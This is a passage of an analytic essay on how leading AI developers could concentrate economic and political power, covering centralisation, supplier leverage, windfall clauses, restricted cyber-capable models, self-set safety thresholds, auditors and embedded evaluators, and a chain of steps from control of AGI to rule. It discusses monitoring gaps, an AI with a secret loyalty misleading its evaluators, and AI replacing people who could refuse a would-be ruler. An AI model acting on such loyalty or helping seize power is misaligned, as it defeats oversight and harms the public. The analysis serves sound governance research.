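Even without favours from government, very large organisations might outcompete smaller ones because AI makes them better run. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could not run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. A shopkeeper, for example, knows what the neighbours like to buy, and much of this knowledge is hard to write down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case for local decision-making because it can turn knowledge that was only in people's heads into data that a company can copy, and can process far more data than any head office could without it.

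Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example in a chain of cafés. Each of them decides how much effort to put in, and people try harder if they own assets that would still earn them something after a falling-out. Let λ be how many times more valuable an extra bit of a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates all the assets. Let α be the fraction of the uncoordinated value that a manager could get by working alone. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

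λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could get 20% of the value alone, it is better for headquarters to own the assets only if coordination makes the managers' effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. When managers can't pass on their knowledge, headquarters can't use the assets without them, so it is better for the managers to own the assets.

With N managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K of their businesses, the condition becomes

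λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α still at 20%, if headquarters can follow 20 of them, central ownership does better when coordination multiplies the value of effort by about 6. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a multiple of about 1.2 is enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may do better even at lower multiples.

American retailing has moved in this direction for decades. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger and that their industries become more concentrated.

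This evidence is suggestive at best, because shops grew larger for many reasons and none of the evidence involves AI that can do most intellectual work. It is also weak evidence that AI developers will get the money. Walmart used computers to become the world's largest company by revenue, but its computer suppliers did not end up owning its shops.

AI developers might do better than computer makers did at competing with their own customers. If a retail chain writes down everything its managers know so that an AI can use it, that knowledge becomes easy to copy. The AI's developer may be well placed to copy it and could then run a competing chain. Contracts can forbid this, but a customer would find a breach hard to prove. So far, developers have had little success at running shops. Anthropic let one of its models make the main decisions for a small shop, and the model lost money and made some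 absurd choices.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several things that could keep decisions local. AI may do worse in rare situations with little data, signals take time to travel, and laws may require a human doctor or pilot. By their reasoning, AI could also give an independent café the purchasing and planning skills that only a chain's head office has now. They expect more centralisation on balance, but their model leaves out antitrust law and people's wish to keep humans in charge of some decisions, which they discuss separately.

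### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A company could in theory come to dominate production simply by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose it produces 1% of world output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the world grows by 5%. After t years, the company's output divided by everyone else's is

(1/99) × (2/1.05)^t

| Years of faster growth | Company's share of world output |
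|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 14 | 99% |

The company's share of world output passes half after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen, and it can get there without using an army or breaking any laws.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this route for countries and, more briefly, for companies. AGI and robots would let an economy turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth could keep speeding up. A country that started ahead would then grow faster than the others and increase its lead, whereas countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. The essay calls its conclusions speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth greatly.

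Trade is the first obstacle. If the rest of the world trades freely, it acts as one large economy, so a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow it. Being the largest single country, with a quarter of world output, isn't enough. Forethought thinks an AI lead might get the United States past half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. But copying would make it hard to stay ahead, and the United States could prevent copying only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its own companies from selling their best technology abroad.

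A company would keep its secrets better than a country full of competing businesses, but it would start with far fewer physical assets. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought first estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI, so nine doublings would take nine years. It later added that an intelligence explosion in software might come first and make much faster doubling possible. It considers the company scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

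The weakest assumption in the table's calculation is that the rest of the economy grows by only 5% a year. A company that doubles every year needs income, and the obvious way to get it is to sell its AI, which would make its customers grow faster too. If they grew by 30% a year, the company would need almost eleven years to pass half of world output. A company that refused to sell its AI would avoid this problem, but it would have less money to build or buy everything it needed, from mines to factories.

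Forethought gives the example of a superintelligent American AI telling German factory workers how to build robots. If one company supplies the AI, it can charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, but if several compete, the German firms may keep most of it. In either case the robots are in Germany, and German engineers can take them apart. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that far less technology would leak once AI systems replaced human staff, because there would be no employees left to bribe or poach. This seems right for software secrets but much less so for a robot that a customer already owns.

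### How long would the monopoly have to last?

The company's advantage has to last for the whole period. If it doubles for three years and then grows no faster than anyone else, its share stops at 7%. This would be more than ten times Walmart's current share but only about a quarter of the United States' share.

A real developer would start much lower than 1%. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Four such quarters would equal about 0.06% of world output, and from there the company would need over eleven years to pass half. Its true starting share would be even lower, because revenue overstates a company's share of output, as it does for Walmart.

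Starting from 1%, the company has to double about 6.6 times relative to the rest of the world to reach half. To do so within the three-month lead that the top developer seems to have now, it would have to complete each doubling in less than two weeks. That pace is conceivable for software during an intelligence explosion, but no industrial base has ever doubled nearly that fast. A developer would therefore probably have to use a short lead to secure a longer monopoly. Forethought suggests that the developer could buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules, make the government dependent on its services or sabotage its rivals.

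Competition makes such a monopoly look distant. Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economic adviser, has described competition among the leading AI developers as fierce. Smith once held a similar view and wondered whether AI would resemble airlines or solar power, which are vital to the economy but earn low profits. He changed his mind because AI agents that write software began to bring in large sums and Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

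Events since then support Furman more than the later Smith. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar revenue, so neither has a monopoly, and Google and Meta held the top four places on Arena in late November. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, says it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.

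Strong competition now is weak evidence about competition after an intelligence explosion, since the explosion might end it. The cost of training could also reduce the number of competitors. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI to the huge computers of the 1960s and worries that the few organisations able to afford such systems will capture all the value. Personal computers eventually ended the dominance of those machines, but AI systems have so far improved by getting bigger. The essay still argues that laws and institutions can prevent concentration.

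### Slow customers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if models improve quickly. Factories had electricity for decades before they gained much from it, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric motors. Adoption may be slower still in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

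Anthropic's sales are growing quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. That group includes more than half of the Fortune 500. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

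These figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. A large company can spend $100,000 on AI without changing how it works, and five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Growth has also slowed, though it is still extremely fast. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose by 47% in the third.

Slow adoption limits how much the leading developer can earn from others and gives rivals time to catch up. Slow adoption would matter less to a developer that used its AI to run its own laboratories and factories, because it wouldn't have to persuade anyone else to reorganise.

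### Chips, clouds and power

AI developers depend on a few suppliers: Nvidia to design chips, TSMC to manufacture them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google to provide computing capacity. Anthropic and OpenAI also reach many of their customers through those three cloud companies, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. All three also build their own AI.

The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and the $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than one year's revenue. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would struggle to pay, and its suppliers would be in a strong position to take shares or control instead.

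Those suppliers already own part of Anthropic. Amazon and Google each hold shares worth more than $100 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. If Anthropic became the dominant developer, much of its profit would go to these suppliers.

Suppliers can't simply dictate terms, however. Nvidia needs buyers for its chips, and a developer with AGI might design better ones itself. A fast-growing leader could also buy its suppliers, as Carvalho fears. But building a new chip factory would take years, and until then a supplier or its government could refuse to sell.

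Electricity is harder to replace. If a company's data centres use one gigawatt and their use doubles every year, they will need 128 gigawatts after seven years, roughly a quarter of average American demand today. More efficient chips would reduce the need, but factories and robots would add to it. Building that much generating capacity takes land, equipment and government permits, which gives governments several chances to stop a company they distrust. They would lose this leverage if they had already exempted AI companies from the rules, as in Carvalho's story.

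### Promises to share a windfall

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a very large share of world output. Companies might agree to this because the promise costs them almost nothing today, before they have such profits.

A clause could take 1% of a company's profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any profits above that. A company with profits of 2% of world output, or $2.2 trillion, would owe about $230 billion a year. This is about a tenth of its profits but only about $28 for each person on Earth, so a clause would need much higher rates to replace lost wages.

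The clause could also raise no money when it matters most, because a company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would spend everything it earned on chips, factories and research, and might report no profit for years. Anthropic, which had an operating loss in the third quarter, would owe nothing under any such clause. And if a company became powerful enough to ignore courts, it could ignore the clause too.

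Giving away shares avoids the problem of hidden or reinvested profits, because shares gain value as the company grows. Kahawatungu reports that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to a public benefit fund. At the offering price, 5% of the shares outstanding would be worth about $55 billion. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so the fund would have to sell shares to spend much. Each sale would reduce its claim on later growth.

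### Taxing AI income

Governments don't need a company's consent to tax it, but the type of tax matters. In the earlier example, the leader can charge $11 for a task and has costs of $3. A 50% tax on its $8 rent takes $4, so the company still gains $4 by selling. But the tax reduces the reward for research, so a very high rate could slow progress.

A tax on each use of AI is a poor way to tax a leader's rent while competition is strong, but it becomes a better one as competition disappears. If the government charges $5 for each use of any model, the open model costs $6 instead of $1, and the leader can raise its price from $11 to $16, including the tax. The customer pays the whole tax and the leader keeps the same rent. If the leader has no rival, the customer still won't pay more than $100 in total, so the tax comes out of the leader's rent.

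Carvalho points out that an AI company can avoid taxes on its profits by placing its intellectual property in a tax haven and having its subsidiaries elsewhere pay to use it, which moves the profits to the haven. Countries without a leading developer would find this especially hard to stop, so they might be unable to replace the income tax they would lose as workers lost jobs. The United States is in a stronger position because the leading companies have staff, data centres and owners there, though Carvalho expects those companies to demand influence over spending in return for paying tax.

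### Letting everyone buy shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that ordinary companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere be free to buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or impose punitive taxes. Foreign powers would then share in the profits and have less reason to race or to attack. Bostrom considers the model imperfect but realistic, because it is close to current practice.

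Bostrom compares open investment with an AGI project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If only Americans owned a national project, in equal shares, about 4% of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be 0.96. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly more equal, but both figures are extremely high. Most people own few shares or none, and someone who has just lost a job to AI cannot afford to buy any.

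Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is an early example of how the public can share in an AI company's gains without getting much control over it. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares on offer were for individual investors. But the offering covered only about 7% of the company, so individuals could get at most about 1.5% of it. Public shareholders also can't outvote the seven founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

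Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but he allows for shares with different voting rights, so the proposal could spread income without spreading power. A pledge against punitive taxes would also make it harder to tax an enormous rent later.

His proposal also has two versions, and he doesn't choose between them. With several companies, competition keeps prices down, and people who own no shares benefit as customers. With a single company, governments might subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips and waive antitrust rules so that it could buy those rivals. In the rent example, this would remove the next-best model and let the company charge up to $100 for a task instead of $11. Its shareholders would gain, and everyone else would have to rely on the host government to restrain a monopoly it had helped create.

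## Control over security standards

A government that wants to restrain a leading AI company has to know what the company's systems can do, and often only the company can tell it. *Control over security standards* means the ability to settle what counts as safe or secure enough, and who may have dangerous tools. It covers three decisions that different people could make:

- who gets the best tools for finding and repairing weaknesses in the world's software
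- when an AI model is too dangerous to release
- what the formal standards and laws say.

A lead in AI gives a developer influence over security standards. Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that can break into systems no other model can. Only that developer knows which systems are weak, so it chooses whom to warn. Its own staff measure how dangerous the model is and decide whether to sell it. Legislators who want a law on such models have to ask the developer what the law should cover. This influence lasts until a rival builds a similar model or the developer lets outsiders test its model.

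### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; and Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Over 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised $4 million to open-source security groups.

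Anthropic chose the partners. Its criterion, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is sensible, but organisations that Anthropic left out had no one to appeal to. At least five of the eleven launch partners, or their parent companies, now own shares in Anthropic. Those five also run or supply much of the world's computing, so almost any list would have included them.

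The danger was real. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, by Anthropic's count. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, repaired 271 flaws after one pass with the model, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. Mozilla's repairs are better evidence than Anthropic's total because another organisation judged the flaws worth fixing.

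### Governments have to ask

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the model, Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reported. Government agencies also wanted access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes talks between the White House and Anthropic on the terms, while the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think a governance framework for such models existed, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

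Anthropic then wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, but the White House opposed the plan. Its reasons were security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was already using the model.

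No European government had access to the tool when euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May. Germany's central bank had urged the EU to demand access, because banks could not realistically test their defences against a tool they did not have. Switzerland's financial regulator thought immediate, broad access would itself be a risk, because the findings could overwhelm the banks' security teams.

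In early June Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Ten days later the US government forbade any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch both off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned that users could get round the models' safeguards. Two weeks after the ban, the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and a few days later it lifted the controls.

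Anthropic did not have sole control over who could use its models. It drew up the first list of permitted users, but the US government could hold up the second and shut the models down altogether. European governments could do neither, and it made little difference to a bank in Frankfurt whether Anthropic or the US government had refused it access.

OpenAI has restricted access in a similar way. In the summer it was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. In September it announced GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed in its own "Critical" category for cybersecurity, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI said more defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

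Restricted access has since become routine. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The staff who approve applications therefore decide which security firms can sell the best protection. Everyone else relies on a powerful company for safety, which the security expert Bruce Schneier calls "feudal security".

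### What a head start is worth

Restricted access helps defenders only if they can repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. Suppose a model finds 10,000 flaws at once, defenders can repair 1,000 a month, and a rival releases a similar model after six months. By then, the defenders will have repaired 6,000 flaws, and attackers can look for the other 4,000. Finding flaws faster would not help the defenders, but if they could repair 2,000 a month, they would finish in five months.

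Anthropic agrees that fixing software flaws is slower than finding them. Someone has to verify each flaw, report it to the software's maintainers and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. The company has begun moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

An organisation without access can start only when the rival's model comes out, which is also when attackers can start. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so partners it had by June were at most 0.1% of that total. This share understates the protection, because a repair to a web browser protects everyone who installs the update, but such repairs don't help a hospital that runs old software from a firm that has closed.

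The head start was also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI put Astra in its Critical category three months later, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. On one cybersecurity test, Anthropic reports 61.7% for its Mythos 5.1 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The two companies' scores come from different tasks, so the models may not be equally capable.

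At the present pace of progress, a developer might have the best security tools to itself for a few months. That would let it choose who gets protection first, but probably wouldn't be long enough to make the rest of the world depend on it. But if capability doubled every month, a five-month lead would make the developer's model 32 times as capable as its rivals' models, and it might find flaws that they could not.

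### Secret weaknesses in encryption

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic learned of weaknesses in existing encryption methods that almost nobody else knew about. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to move to new encryption faster because AI companies had privately disclosed the weaknesses. An official would not name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

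The public still doesn't know what is wrong. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several common encryption methods but doesn't say that anyone has broken them. OpenAI said the companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

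Keeping the method secret is defensible, since publishing it would help attackers before most people had upgraded. But cryptographers usually judge an attack by reading it, and they cannot read this one. The best available evidence that the findings are sound is that two competing companies reached them independently, which also suggests that other laboratories could find the weaknesses.

Outsiders can also look at how the companies are protecting themselves. The American government's existing deadlines for moving its most important systems to the new encryption are 2030 and 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and everyone else has to plan without knowing why the two companies moved their dates.

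The week confused even specialists. Just before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a different, theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind the *new* encryption, which independent cryptographers called impractical. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Traders could profit greatly from knowing about such an announcement early, so companies that make these discoveries need strict rules on staff trading.

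### When is a model too dangerous to release?

Under a safety policy, the developer itself usually names an ability that worries it, such as helping people make biological weapons, chooses tests for that ability, and sets a threshold. It then runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and picks the safeguards. It can also rewrite the policy.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Words such as "many" and "well-defended" leave room for judgement. OpenAI nevertheless applied the label to Astra and withheld functions that it could have sold, so a threshold that a company writes for itself can limit what it sells.

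Companies have also loosened these policies. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities for which it sets thresholds and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

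This change has a serious argument behind it, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that may be less careful. But the condition excuses nearly everyone. If a lead had to be six months to count as significant, nobody would have to pause, however dangerous the models became, because the top developer seems to be about three months ahead. The company also judges the size of its own lead, and it can't see its rivals' unreleased models.

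The US government has started to set thresholds of its own. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created classified tests of cyber ability, administered by the NSA, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. An earlier plan set this period at 90 days, and the order expressly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to an analysis on Mondaq. According to the same analysis, participation is likely to be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks harm to its reputation and closer scrutiny.

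The government blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after that order, using export controls, an older power that needs no new licensing system. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the following two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That is a much broader test than safety. Companies that set their own thresholds may set them too low, but officials who set thresholds in secret can use them to punish a company they dislike, and neither the public nor the company could easily prove it.

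### Promises and laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

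On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditing could therefore start a month before the standards exist.

Other rules have more force:

| Rule | Who decides what is safe enough | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
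|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Its staff, an auditor it hires and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | The company, which must publish its safety framework and follow it | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The company first, but the European Commission can overrule it | The Commission, with outside experts if it wants them | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
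| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company, through a process that the standard describes | A certification firm that the company pays | Loss of the certificate |

California passed SB 53 in 2025 with Anthropic's public support. The law makes large developers keep their own promises, which the accord does not. They must also send California summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement is unusual and valuable because outsiders can't see internal use. But the fine of up to $1 million is tiny for such companies, since Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue.

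The EU's powers are much stronger. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a general-purpose model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. A fine of 3% of revenue over four quarters like Anthropic's last one would be about $2 billion. But under the detailed code that accompanies the law, developers still define which risks they consider acceptable. The Commission also needs people who can tell when a definition is too lenient, and it competes for them with companies that pay far more.

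ISO, the international standards body, works with its sister organisation IEC through committees on which countries vote. Companies influence these committees because their employees often serve as the experts. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI risks. A certificate shows that a company follows a documented process, not that a particular model is safe. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write. At the rate of recent years, the model at the top of Epoch AI's index would change about twenty times in that period.

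These rules let developers decide most of what counts as safe. None of them gives the leading developer formal authority over its competitors, but its definition of safety is the natural one to copy because the leader has experience with the most capable models.

### A standard with a hidden weakness

Experts who write a standard can also use it against the people who rely on it. In 2006 the American standards agency, NIST, approved several methods of generating the random numbers that encryption needs to make secret keys. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

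The method used two fixed constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. At each step it multiplied Q by a secret number r to make its output, and multiplied P by r to make the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number e for which P = eQ can multiply the output by e to get the next secret number, because e × rQ = rP. The method discarded a small part of each output, but a computer can quickly try all the possibilities for the missing part. That person can then predict every later "random" number and any keys made from those numbers.

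Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. They showed that whoever chose the constants might know e, but they couldn't show that anyone did, because working out e from P and Q alone is practically impossible. The standard would have looked the same whether or not the constants had been chosen honestly.

NIST did not advise people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG until 2013, after press reports on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST later removed it from the standard. ISO had also adopted the method, so a second committee had missed the problem. Reuters reported that RSA, a security company, had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

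The case involved a government agency, and no leading AI developer is known to have done anything like it. It shows how a standard-setter with more expertise than its users could gain an advantage that would last even if the expertise spread. But outsiders found the danger within about a year, because the method was public and they understood the mathematics as well as its designers did. If a developer far more capable than everyone else proposed a flawed security method, outsiders might not be able to find the flaw.

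Standards bodies have good defences against this kind of trick. They can require designers to derive constants by a public procedure that leaves them no choice of values, or hold an open competition, as NIST did for the new encryption that the NSA now recommends. Researchers from many countries submitted designs and spent years attacking one another's. A government in a hurry, perhaps because a company had privately reported a new threat, might skip those years of testing.

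### Do warnings of danger serve the companies?

James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025 that warnings about superintelligence help companies claim authority over the rules, because the people building a technology that could end the world seem to be the only ones who understand it well enough to govern it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* makes the related argument that grand promises about a technology that doesn't exist yet can persuade governments to plan around the companies that make them.

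Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has raised a commercial version of the objection, warning against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. A safety law that cost every developer $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $68 billion, but half the revenue of one with sales of $100 million. SB 53 avoids much of this problem because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

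Companies profit from the dangers they describe. OpenAI builds models that could help attackers and also sells defensive cybersecurity, which Fortune reports it regards as a critical source of revenue. However, restricted access does not seem to have been especially lucrative for Anthropic, judging by its prices. In April it listed Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), on top of the free credits. Mythos 5.2, which is more capable and still restricted, starts at $8.

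A company's warning can serve its interests and still be true. Mozilla would have needed to make its 271 repairs whatever Anthropic's motives were. O'Sullivan's objection applies better to forecasts of superintelligence, which nobody can test yet, than to software flaws that another organisation has already fixed.

The companies' defenders reply that firms seeking control over the rules would not accept so many outside limits. Anthropic backed SB 53, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the EU's code. Amazon's part in the June shutdown is also hard to explain as simple regulatory capture, since Amazon warned about Anthropic's models despite owning a large stake in the company.

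This reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic had no legal choice in June, and SB 53 largely requires things the company already did. Support for a rule is better evidence of good faith when the rule would force the company to change. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required yearly outside audits and that the governor vetoed in 2024. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that leave the important judgements to its own staff.

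### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside auditors could check those judgements, but their position is weak. The company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the contract. Under the accord, auditors also assess whether a company's controls work properly, so a company could pass with controls that work as designed but are far too lax.

Embedded evaluators, who come from an outside organisation but work inside the company with access to its unreleased models, would see more. They could watch a model during training, long before a release decision, and notice if staff used a version without safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

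How much misuse evaluators detect depends on what the company lets them examine. Suppose one in every thousand internal sessions involves misuse. If evaluators read 500 sessions chosen at random, they have a 39% chance of seeing at least one case. With 3,000 sessions, the chance is 95%. These probabilities don't apply if the company chooses the sessions, so evaluators need complete logs and the right to choose what to examine.

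The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations its own inspectors at each nuclear plant. They know the plant well, but they work for the government, and the operator can't dismiss them. AI evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have no such protection, and they may grow reluctant to criticise colleagues they see every day. A law could fix the most serious of these problems by giving a public body the power to appoint evaluators, rotate them between companies and publish their main findings.

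It would also have to specify what happens when evaluators think a model is too dangerous. If they can only write a report, a company in a close race can proceed anyway. The right to delay a release or internal use for 30 days while a regulator decides would give evaluators some power. The regulator would need protection from political pressure, for the reasons the June shutdown made clear.

The capability gap limits all these arrangements. People already need AI to search a large model's code and logs for problems, and the best AI for this may be the developer's own. Evaluators who use it are relying on the system they are supposed to check, which could have a secret loyalty to the developer. They could use a rival's model for a second opinion, but that works only while the rival's model is nearly as capable.

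## From control of AGI to political power

Evaluators who rely on a developer's own AI might miss a secret loyalty in it. The harm could be much greater if a government ran its ministries or its army on the same AI.

Control over information, research, production or security standards isn't political power in the usual sense. A company could have all four and still be unable to pass a law or put anyone in prison. For its leaders to rule a state, four more things would have to happen:

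1. AI systems replace the people whose cooperation rulers need.
2. A few people command those systems.
3. The state depends on the systems, or cannot see what they are doing.
4. The state does not act in time.

The four kinds of control reinforce one another. Control over production gives the company AI workers and money, and control over research might give it weapons that a state can't match. A company that advises ministers and also measures the danger of its own models is well placed to delay any action against it. But none of this gives it command of an army, which it would have to get through the state's dependence on its systems or from someone who already has that command.

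The whole chain is less likely than any one of its steps. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of following from the ones before it, the chain would have a 6% chance of completion. At 80% for each step, the chance would be 41%. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and moderate disagreements about each step can lead to very different conclusions.

### Why rulers need other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or held back. Enough members got into the building to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. Machines that obeyed only the president might have kept the members out.

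People can also stop a plot by exposing it. Suppose each person in a plot independently has a 1% chance of refusing to take part or informing on the others. The chance that nobody does either is 90% with ten people, 37% with a hundred, and less than one in 20,000 with a thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, because real conspirators watch and encourage one another, but a would-be ruler gains a lot by needing ten people instead of a thousand.

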